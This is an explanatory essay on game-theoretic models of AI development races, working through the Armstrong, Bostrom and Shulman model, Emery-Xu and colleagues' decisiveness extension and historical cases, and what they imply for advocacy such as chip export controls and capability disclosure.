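# Game-theoretic models of AI races and what they imply for the value of governance advocacy

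## What a race model is and which of its parts advocacy can move

A race model is a mathematical game in which rival companies or states trade safety for speed because the first to build a powerful technology gains most. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) traces the idea to economists' work on patent races in the 1970s and 1980s. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal version for artificial intelligence (AI), and many others have followed. Modellers study how much safety the racers give up to finish first, and how that changes when they are more hostile, know more about each other, are more closely matched or fear disaster more.

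These models matter to governance advocates, who try to persuade governments or the public to adopt laws, controls, agreements or attitudes concerning AI. Many hope to reduce the chance of a disaster, such as people losing control of a very capable system. But a law or public campaign also changes the conditions under which rivals race, and it can change several of them at once.

Chip export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, are a good example. In its policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, asked Washington to tighten those controls and so lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese laboratories. Most of the paper is about authoritarian power, but Anthropic also argued on safety grounds that if American and Chinese laboratories are closely matched, firms will feel pressure to release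 models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He was not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he thought tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic also says it wants, but he allowed that the controls might still be worth it. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, defends the controls as a way to limit the spread of dangerous AI, but concedes that they create winners and losers and somewhat hamper talks with China. It responds that other organisations can hold those talks.

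If Anthropic and Ding are both right about the facts, an advocate who backs chip controls for safety reasons widens a cautious leader's lead and also makes the rival more hostile. The wider lead may let the leader slow down, but the hostility may make both sides less willing to lose. Whether the advocate has lowered the risk depends on the size of the two effects and how they combine, which is hard to judge without writing the problem down as a model.

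### Players, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a game has two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and payoffs. The players here are companies or states. A strategy is a player's full plan of action, which in a game with one move is a single choice, such as testing thoroughly or rushing. A payoff is a number for how good the player considers an outcome, and it can reflect fear, pride or guilt as well as money. Where chance plays a part, the player multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and adds the results.

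A player's best reply is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone is playing a best reply, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every player may still prefer some other combination that none of them can reach alone. A game can also have several equilibria. The theory then doesn't determine which one the players will reach, and the outcome depends heavily on what each player expects the others to do.

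### What safety costs a racer

In most race models each player chooses a safety level, s, which is the probability that the player's technology works without disaster. Testing and staged release take time, so a higher safety level slows the player down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call safety a tax on capability in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

Armstrong and colleagues used a very simple version of the tax. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, and the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

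A team with capability 1.5 that chooses full safety scores 0.5. A weaker team with capability 1.2 can beat it by lowering its own safety level to 0.6, which gives a score of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. The stronger team can retake the lead at a safety level of 0.85, and the weaker one can respond by dropping to 0.5. The teams keep cutting safety until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains enough from a little more speed to justify the added danger. This happens because a team's caution protects everyone but slows only that team.

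Other modellers write the trade-off differently. Roussel and colleagues let each state either pause, with s = 1, or race, with s = 0.85. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed between zero and one at every moment, and the danger comes from outrunning a safety threshold that advances at its own steady rate. In all three versions, a racer gains speed by accepting a risk that its rivals share.

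### A prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma

Whether racers cut corners depends on the order of their payoffs, as a small example shows.

Suppose two equally capable rivals each choose to be careful (s = 1) or hasty (some lower s). The hasty one wins if they choose differently, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. Each player values its own safe victory at 10 and a disaster at 0. The two are such bitter enemies that each also values the other's safe victory at 0. Two careful players then expect 5 each. A lone hasty player expects 10 × s, and its careful rival expects 0. Two hasty players expect 5 × s each.

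If haste works safely 80% of the time, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell lists the player's own payoff first and the rival's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma (hasty s = 0.8) | Rival careful | Rival hasty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| Hasty | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If haste works safely only 40% of the time, the same rivals are in a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

| Trust dilemma (hasty s = 0.4) | Rival careful | Rival hasty |
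| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Hasty | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the first game, haste gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. It yields 8 rather than 5 against a careful rival, and 4 rather than 0 against a hasty one. Mutual haste is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the dilemma by this ordering of outcomes, from best to worst: exploiting a careful rival, mutual care, mutual haste, and being exploited. In the second game, the top two outcomes are reversed. Against a careful rival, care yields 5 and haste 4, so mutual care is an equilibrium. Mutual haste is also an equilibrium, because against a hasty rival haste yields 2 and care 0.

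In the prisoner's dilemma, a persuader has to change the payoffs, for example through a penalty large enough to make haste the worse choice, because haste is otherwise the best reply even to a rival who is sure to be careful. In the trust dilemma, it can be enough to convince one side that the other will be careful. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, the expected payoff is 5p for care and 4p + 2(1 − p) for haste, so care is the better choice once p exceeds two thirds. That threshold falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes this point and argues that the real race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a trust dilemma. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, restraint is the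 better choice once the probability that the rival holds back exceeds one in nine.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that in a stag hunt the hard part of a treaty is verification and assurance, and enforcement matters much less. By the same logic, an advocate who persuades a government that its rival is already racing can bring about a race that neither government wanted. Robert Jervis applied the stag hunt to states in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The conditions he listed as favouring cooperation include small gains from exploiting others, small losses from being exploited, and each side's expectation that the other will cooperate.

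The type of game also depends on how much the players mind losing. Enmity, e, runs from 0 (the rival's safe victory is as good as one's own) to 1 (it is as bad as disaster). In the example above, two careful players now expect 10 × (1 − e/2) each, and a lone hasty player still expects 10 × s. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when s is greater than 1 − e/2 and a trust dilemma when it is smaller. The dividing line is 0.5 at e = 1 and 0.9 at e = 0.2, so lowering enmity from 1 to 0.2 would turn the first table's game, where haste is 80% safe, from a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even with the same technology.

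The risk from unsafe development can also change which outcomes are stable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a calculation for two players who each stick to either safe or unsafe development. If both are safe, each earns 59. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6 multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster. When the maximum risk is below about 0.515, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Between about 0.515 and 0.921, it is also stable for both to be safe, and above that range mutual safety is the only stable outcome.

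### The quantities, and who might move them

Besides enmity and the risk of haste, modellers vary the winner's advantage, which is how much more a player gets from winning the race than from losing it safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this equals enmity (e), because a player's own safe victory is worth 1 and a rival's is worth 1 − e. Later models partly separate the two. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner's advantage depends on hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly a win turns into military power.

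The capability gap (Δ) is the difference in ability between the leader and the laggard before either gives up any safety. Decisiveness (m) is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race; when it is low, luck matters more. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, focuses on decisiveness and also varies whether players know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The number of racers also matters, as does how bad the players believe a disaster would be compared with the prize for winning.

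The word "perceived" matters for advocacy because states act on what they believe about the race, as Roussel and colleagues point out, and argument can change those beliefs even when laboratories and chips stay the same. Strategic-stakes rhetoric, the public argument that whoever leads in AI will gain decisive military or political power, affects only beliefs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects American examples, including a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project and President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Warnings of disaster also affect beliefs. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and several company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

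The table below pairs six kinds of advocacy with the quantities each could plausibly move. It does not show whether each quantity would go up or down.

| What the advocate promotes | Quantities it could move | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export controls | Capability gap, enmity, number of racers | The computing power each side can buy; how the rival interprets the policy; who can afford to compete |
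| Strategic-stakes rhetoric | Perceived winner's advantage, perceived decisiveness, enmity, number of racers | Beliefs about what victory brings, how narrow a lead secures it and what a rival would do with it; who decides to enter |
| Warnings of disaster | Perceived cost of disaster, perceived winner's advantage | Beliefs about how bad a failure would be and how powerful the technology is |
| Transparency rules | Information, capability gap, enmity | What racers know about each other; what a laggard can copy; how far rivals trust each other |
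| Domestic safety rules | Safety levels in one country, capability gap, number of racers | The minimum precautions at home; speed relative to foreign rivals; the cost of entering |
| International agreements | Safety levels everywhere, information, enmity | A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every racer at once; inspection; dealings between the parties |

Every row has more than one entry, so the chip case is typical. Some rows also overlap. Some listeners take a warning that AI could overpower its makers as news that AI will be very powerful, which is also the message of stakes rhetoric. One campaign also often promotes several rows together. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to press for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

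### Two questions

Anyone who uses a race model has to answer two questions. The first is what follows from the model's assumptions, which algebra can settle. The second is whether the model fits the world, which takes evidence about real companies and governments. Someone who calls an AI treaty hopeless because the race is a prisoner's dilemma may have the algebra right, but they still have to show that the US and Chinese governments rank the outcomes the way a prisoner's dilemma requires.

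The weaker part of a race model is often its fit to the real situation. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a political science article, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate models of international cooperation. Even Anthropic, in the paper that calls for a bigger lead, warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage instead. Ding found that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to spread through economies and armies. If AI spreads as slowly, the prize for developing it first is smaller than most race models assume.

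To support his doubts about a large American lead, Ding quoted Armstrong and colleagues' finding that, when teams know only their own capability, adding more teams sometimes raises the danger and sometimes lowers it. This is weak support, because the finding concerns the number of teams, while Anthropic's claim concerned the distance between two of them, which is a separate quantity in the model. Ding also objected that chip controls damage cooperation, but that is a claim about how Beijing reacts, which a theorem can't settle.

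## The basic model: enmity, information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues' model is simple enough that a few lines of algebra show where the two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 stop undercutting each other. That point depends on how much each team minds losing and what it knows about its rival.

### The set-up

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. All teams choose their safety levels, s, at the same time. As before, the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner's AI runs, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

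A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where e is enmity and is the same between all teams. Enmity equals the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to turn a certain, safe defeat into a win. A firm that would lose its whole market to the winner has high enmity in this sense, even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops from full safety to none adds 1 to its score. If µ is 0.5, this gain is twice the largest possible difference in capability, so even a weak team can win by being reckless. If µ is 5, a reckless weak team usually still loses.

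### When no team knows any capability

Teams that know nothing about their capabilities have no reason to behave differently from one another. In the symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

To find s, suppose one team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because it overtakes any rival that was just ahead, and a larger µ makes it less likely that a rival is that close. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is ε × es/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less safe by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

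In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en),

or full safety if that figure is above 1. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with µ = 1 each choose a safety level of one half.

### When each team knows only its own capability

A team can now choose its safety level based on its own capability, x, so the equilibrium is a function, s(x). More capable teams get higher scores, so a team wins if the other n − 1 teams all have lower capability. The probability of this is (x/µ)^(n−1).

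A cut of ε now takes the team past rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) above its own, where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The reach is longer than ε because stronger rivals are also more careful, which holds their scores down. The team's chance of winning rises by

ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [(1 − s′(x))µ^(n−1)].

The rest of the argument is the same as before. Multiplying this by es gives the gain, and the cost is ε(x/µ)^(n−1). Setting the two equal, most terms cancel, including µ:

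e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight line through zero solves this equation. Putting s(x) = kx into it gives k = 1/(en − e + 1), so

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. For two bitter enemies this is x/2, so the team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75 and the team with 1.2 chooses 0.6. The stronger team is more careful because it will probably win anyway. Extra speed gains it little, and an unsafe product would cost it a likely victory.

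### When everyone knows every capability

Only the top two teams matter here, and the capability gap between them is Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake, the laggard must set its own safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which happens when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

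s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is at least e. This is the highest safety level that does not tempt the laggard to overtake.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the published version of their work on information hazards, also gives the laggard's safety level, which is (1 − e)Δ/e when Δ is below e. This makes the laggard's score equal to the leader's. The teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 have a gap Δ of 0.3. If e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the laggard's is 0, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If e = 0.5, the leader's is 0.6 and the laggard's is 0.3, and the risk is 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader chooses full safety.

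In this formula, the leader's safety level depends only on the ratio of the gap to enmity, so a policy that doubled both would not change it.

In all three equilibria the most capable team wins, as it would if every team chose full safety, so cutting corners makes the winner's AI more dangerous without changing who wins. This lowers each team's expected payoff, which Bova, Müller and Harack derive in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). With two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and public information, each team expects a payoff of one sixth before it learns its place in the race. Each would expect one half if both were bound to full safety.

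### The risk of disaster

To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the winner's chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Information | Disaster risk at low µ | Disaster risk at higher µ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Private | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)µ^n] |
| Public | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], if µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)µ^n] |

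The strongest of n teams has an average capability of nµ/(n + 1), and the average gap between the top two is µ/(n + 1). Putting those averages into the safety formulas gives the low-µ risks. The formulas in the other column are more complicated because at higher µ some winners reach full safety, which is the upper limit.

For two teams, three settings give these risks:

| Two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
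| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Doubling µ lowers the risk in every column, because recklessness then gives a team less of an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues thought that technology largely determines µ, and suggested only that funders favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

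### Why enmity raises the risk

Halving enmity at µ = 1 cuts the risk from 50% to 0% with no information, from 67% to 56% with private information, and from 67% to 42% with public information. More enmity never lowers the risk in any of the formulas, and it leaves the risk unchanged only where teams with no information already choose full safety. This is because e multiplies the gain from overtaking, es, but does not affect the loss from a less safe product.

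Even so, friendlier rivals are not always safe. With private information and µ = 1, the risk for two teams falls only to 33% as enmity approaches zero. At that point the teams barely care who wins, but they still care whether the winner is careful. The leading team's rival is weaker, and weaker teams are less careful in this equilibrium. If the leading team raised its own safety level, it would let the more dangerous project win.

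Bova and colleagues studied the windfall clause, a promise by firms to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. It lowers effective enmity without changing how firms feel about each other, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the winner gives away half, and every firm considers those donations 40% as bad as a disaster, since it would rather have the money itself. Effective enmity then falls to 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 62.5%, of its original level. With two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and public information, that lowers the risk from 67% to 49%. Firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. But the clause only works if the winner keeps its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such profits may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

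### Is information dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* makes the surprising claim in its abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and about their own. Bostrom had earlier named this kind of effect an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from spreading true information.

The formulas support part of the claim. For any enmity up to 1, complete ignorance is at least as safe as either alternative. A team that does not know its own capability sees a small chance that cutting corners will decide the race and a substantial chance that it would win anyway. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones know that they would probably lose a careful race, so they cut corners.

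Complete ignorance is hard to apply to real rivals, though. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption in 2013 by arguing that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, because real states probably have at least some idea of how to build a new technology. The comparison between private and public information matters more for policy, and the abstract's claim about it is too broad.

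Suppose µ = 2 and e = 1, and the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25%. If they also know each other's, the risk is 70%, because both can see that the race is close. If the weaker team's capability is instead 0.2, the leader still chooses 0.75 with private information, because it doesn't know how far ahead it is. With public information, it sees a gap of 1.3 and chooses full safety, which removes the risk. Public information therefore raises the risk when rivals are close and lowers it when they are far apart. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities in this setting, the risk is 42% with public information and 33% with private information.

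At µ = 1 and e = 0.5 the order reverses, with 42% for public information and 56% for private. At µ = 1 and e = 1 the two are equal. With e fixed at 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.67 and more dangerous above that. In general, for two teams with µ at least e + 1, public information is more dangerous if µ exceeds [(e + 1)² + e²]/(3e). Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube in place of the first square, which does not follow from the 2013 formulas.

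High µ favours secrecy because the probability of a dangerous winner falls faster as µ rises when information is private. With private information, only weak teams take risks, so a dangerous winner requires all n teams to be weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µ^n. With public information, a dangerous winner requires only that the second team be close to the first, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µ. Armstrong and colleagues explain this in the body of their paper and add that public information can be safer when µ and enmity are low.

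### Why more teams can help or hurt

With no information, each extra team lowers everyone's chance of winning. A team that will probably lose has less reason to protect the safety of a product it may never launch, so all teams cut safety and the risk rises. With public information, the risk also rises, because the top two teams are usually closer together in a larger field.

With private information, more rivals make a team of any given capability less careful, but they also make it likelier that the winner is a highly capable team, and such teams take fewer risks. Which effect is stronger depends on µ. At e = 0.5 the risks are:

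| e = 0.5 | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| µ = 1, two teams | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, five teams | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 5, two teams | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| µ = 5, five teams | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Extra teams can lower the risk only when information is private. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, and by then the risk is only about 5% with either number of teams. The finding that Ding quoted is therefore correct, but it describes a small improvement in races that are already fairly safe. A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both speed and risk.

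### The advice that Armstrong and colleagues gave

Armstrong and colleagues most wanted people to work on reducing enmity. They recommended building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects. Better coordination might also let teams agree to leave the Nash equilibrium, which would be most valuable when µ is low. To reduce the number of teams, they again suggested mergers. They expected to have little influence over information, but would encourage sharing it where capability and enmity are low and keeping it secret where either is higher. They also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

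Some of this advice also narrows the gap between teams, which makes the leader less safe. For example, a leader that shares its technology to build trust helps the laggard catch up. Under public information, if sharing halves the gap, enmity has to fall by more than half before the leader becomes any safer.

The effect of a merger also depends on which teams merge. In a comment on *AI arms race*, a post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that merged teams would be more capable and so could be more careful. That holds if the leader is part of the merger. Suppose three bitter enemies have capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0, and everyone knows it. If the top two merge, the gap to the remaining rival grows from 0.3 to at least 0.5, and the leader's safety level rises with it. If the bottom two merge and reach 1.4, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises from 70% to 90%, even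 though there are fewer teams.

In the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues added the caution that the results would point the way to safer development if they persisted in more realistic models.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, and their model gives the lower-scoring team some chance. Safety still falls as enmity rises, and ignorance is still at least as safe as private information. But the safety ranking of private and public information can change when luck matters more.

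Assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster lowers the model's estimate of the risk. In the public case with e = 1, the trailing team has a safety level of zero, which does no harm only because its AI never runs. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more.

The results about information depend most on the assumption that teams choose once and simultaneously. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. When the danger is high enough, holding back becomes an equilibrium, though at intermediate levels racing at full speed is also one. Hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Openness therefore helps in that model by letting firms respond sooner, which is impossible when each team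 chooses only once.

A commenter under *AI arms race* made a related objection about a team's knowledge of its own progress. A laboratory whose leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic might sharply increase its safety effort, but a model in which teams choose their safety level only once can't represent that change. New information can also reduce safety effort. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players took more risks when they fell behind. However, that result came from exploratory analysis, and the risk fell only on the player who took it.

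Armstrong and colleagues also left out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but their algebra extends to this case. With public information, the leader's safety level stops falling once it equals the gap, because the laggard then cannot overtake even if it takes no safety precautions. Safety has no such floor with private information or no information. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 2, having no information is therefore no longer the safest condition. The risk is 75% with no information, 78% with private information and still 67% with public information.

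It is uncertain whether real enmity is that high. Rendall and colleagues think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. That is alarming, but accepting a 20% risk to avoid certain defeat implies an enmity of only 0.2. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) contains a separate model that treats defeat as equal to catastrophe (e = 1), but concedes that this is probably unrealistic because states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

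*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that reducing enmity could make breaking an agreement not to race somewhat more tempting, particularly when the probability of catastrophe is low. Lower enmity makes defeat milder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, somebody always builds the AI, so a milder defeat only gives each team less reason to fight for first place. When teams can agree not to race, it also makes the race itself less frightening.

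## When knowing a rival's capabilities lowers risk and when it raises it

Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect the race in their two-state model, so their results differ from Armstrong and colleagues' on when openness about capabilities is dangerous.

### Adding luck

As before, each state's score is its capability minus its safety level, k = c − s. The scores now determine only the probability that state 1 wins:

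P₁ = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. Suppose two states are level and one lowers its safety level by 0.1, which adds ten percentage points to its risk of disaster. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% at m = 1, to 65% at m = 6 and to 88% at m = 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Their 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applies this to AI. A small lead may settle the race if developers can reach transformative AI by running known algorithms on more computing power, but may not if they need an undiscovered algorithm.

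### How the old result returns

The equilibrium comes from the same comparison of gain and cost as in the basic model. If state 1 lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε × mP₁P₂, winning rather than losing is worth s₁ − (1 − e)s₂, and the cost is ε × P₁. Setting the gain equal to the cost, and doing the same for state 2, gives

s₁ − (1 − e)s₂ = 1/(mP₂) and s₂ − (1 − e)s₁ = 1/(mP₁),

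as long as neither state has reached full safety. Two equally capable states each win half the time, so both choose s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. For them, halving decisiveness does as much for safety as halving enmity.

Suppose state 1 is ahead by Δ and m grows without limit. The leader wins at least half the time, so 1/(mP₁) shrinks to zero and the laggard's safety level approaches (1 − e)s₁. By the leader's equation, the laggard's chance of winning must shrink only as fast as 1/m. It would shrink much faster if the difference in scores stayed fixed, so the two scores must converge, which means s₁ − s₂ = Δ. Combining the two conditions gives s₁ = Δ/e, which is Armstrong and colleagues' result for public information.

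### Two opposite effects of disclosure

Solving the same equations for the rivals from the previous section, with e = 1, gives these risks of disaster when both sides know both capabilities:

| Capabilities | m = 3 | m = 6 | m = 20 | No luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 30% | 61% | 76% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.2 | 7% | 4% | 0.1% | 0% |

Disclosure tells the rivals which row they are in. As in the basic model, it calms distant rivals and makes close ones cut safety.

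Luck matters most in the first row. When a small lead does little to guarantee a win, close rivals gain less by cutting corners, so they are much more careful at m = 3 than at m = 6. But luck also lets the more reckless state win sometimes. At m = 20, the laggard in the first row has a safety level of only 0.06 and still wins 18% of the time, so the risk is higher than with no luck. The same effect explains the small risks in the second row.

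Increasing the role of luck reduces risk-taking less when capabilities are private than when they are public. A weak state doesn't know whether it is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking risks that it would give up if it knew how far behind it was.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the average risks for µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9. Public information was safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. Having no information was at least as safe as having private information at every level of decisiveness. Their formula implies that two states with no information choose full safety until m reaches about 4.8.

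The crossover at 6 does not apply to all parameter values. At µ = 1 and e = 0.5, public information is safer than private information even with no luck. At the values Emery-Xu and colleagues chose, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% with either public or private information, so the extra danger of openness disappears again as m grows without limit. At those values, openness raises risk only in races that are fairly decisive but still involve some luck.

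Risk usually rises with decisiveness (m), which is higher when luck matters less to who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved this for the no-information and private-information cases, except where the risk is zero. For public information, they proved only that the risk is higher in a race without luck than in one that is almost all luck. In their simulations, the risk rose steeply and then fell slightly once m passed 20.

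### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with four cases, one for each combination of information and gap.

| Case | Information | Gap to a capable leader | Risk taken by the laggard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile race of the 1950s | Private | Large | High |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
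| South Africa's nuclear bomb | Private | Small | Low |

The most detailed example is the missile race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet leadership hoped the Americans would believe they were far behind and give up. The US Air Force did believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles by 1959, but the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race.

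Emery-Xu and colleagues' own figures make that doubtful. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so nearly all of the build-up came after it learned that it was far ahead, when the model predicts that it would relax. The case also depends on whether American beliefs count as public or private information. If the Air Force thought it knew the size of the Soviet lead, the model's public case applies, and it predicts that a state so far behind would not race. Emery-Xu and colleagues get the right prediction by treating the information as private, but in their private case states are uncertain about a rival, not deceived by it. Building more missiles also differs from making a new technology less safe, a distinction they draw elsewhere in the paper.

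The space race fits better. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he gave the delayed American programme new urgency. A test failed in December, and an American satellite reached orbit in January. This is good evidence that learning of a close rival makes a government hurry, but weaker evidence about safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues do not show which precautions the Americans dropped, and a failed satellite launch is not a disaster for both sides.

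Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons have not tried to catch up with the nuclear powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to a wide and well-known gap in capabilities. But the treaty also offers peaceful nuclear technology, and a state that broke it would risk retaliation. Either could explain the restraint without the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues also explain North Korea's bomb by its high enmity, which adds a second cause to cover an exception.

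South Africa worked on its bomb in secret from 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, and no rival raced to match it. It is hard to see why this counts as a small gap, since the superpowers were vastly ahead of South Africa, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that its rivals did not know how far they trailed it. Secrecy also protected South Africa from isolation and attack, so it would have had good reason to hide the program even without a race.

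The cases show that governments respond to what they believe about rivals, but give little support for the model's more specific claim that the effect of openness depends on the gap and on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues give only one example of each combination, which they chose knowing how it turned out, and none of the examples includes a measure of safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues take their evidence on decisiveness from the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. That fits the prediction that states take more risks as the path becomes clearer, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which could also explain the change. In a note, the paper cites the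 former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent, when a known and growing lead should have made it more cautious.

### Predictions for advocates

Legislators can't know in advance how close developers' capabilities will be, so a rule that makes every developer reveal its capabilities has to be judged by its average effect across possible races. In the model, such a rule lowers average risk when decisiveness is low. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore think openness helps most in new fields and early stages, and that secrecy is safer near the end of a race. They also suggest using disclosure to identify weak laggards and then offering them technology or payments to stay out of the race. But nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, and a rule passed at an early stage may still be in force near the end.

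Someone deciding whether to publish a capability test often knows more than a legislator. Publishing a result that shows a wide gap should calm both sides, but publishing one that shows a near tie is dangerous if the race is decisive. So publishing only the alarming results would be worse than publishing all of them.

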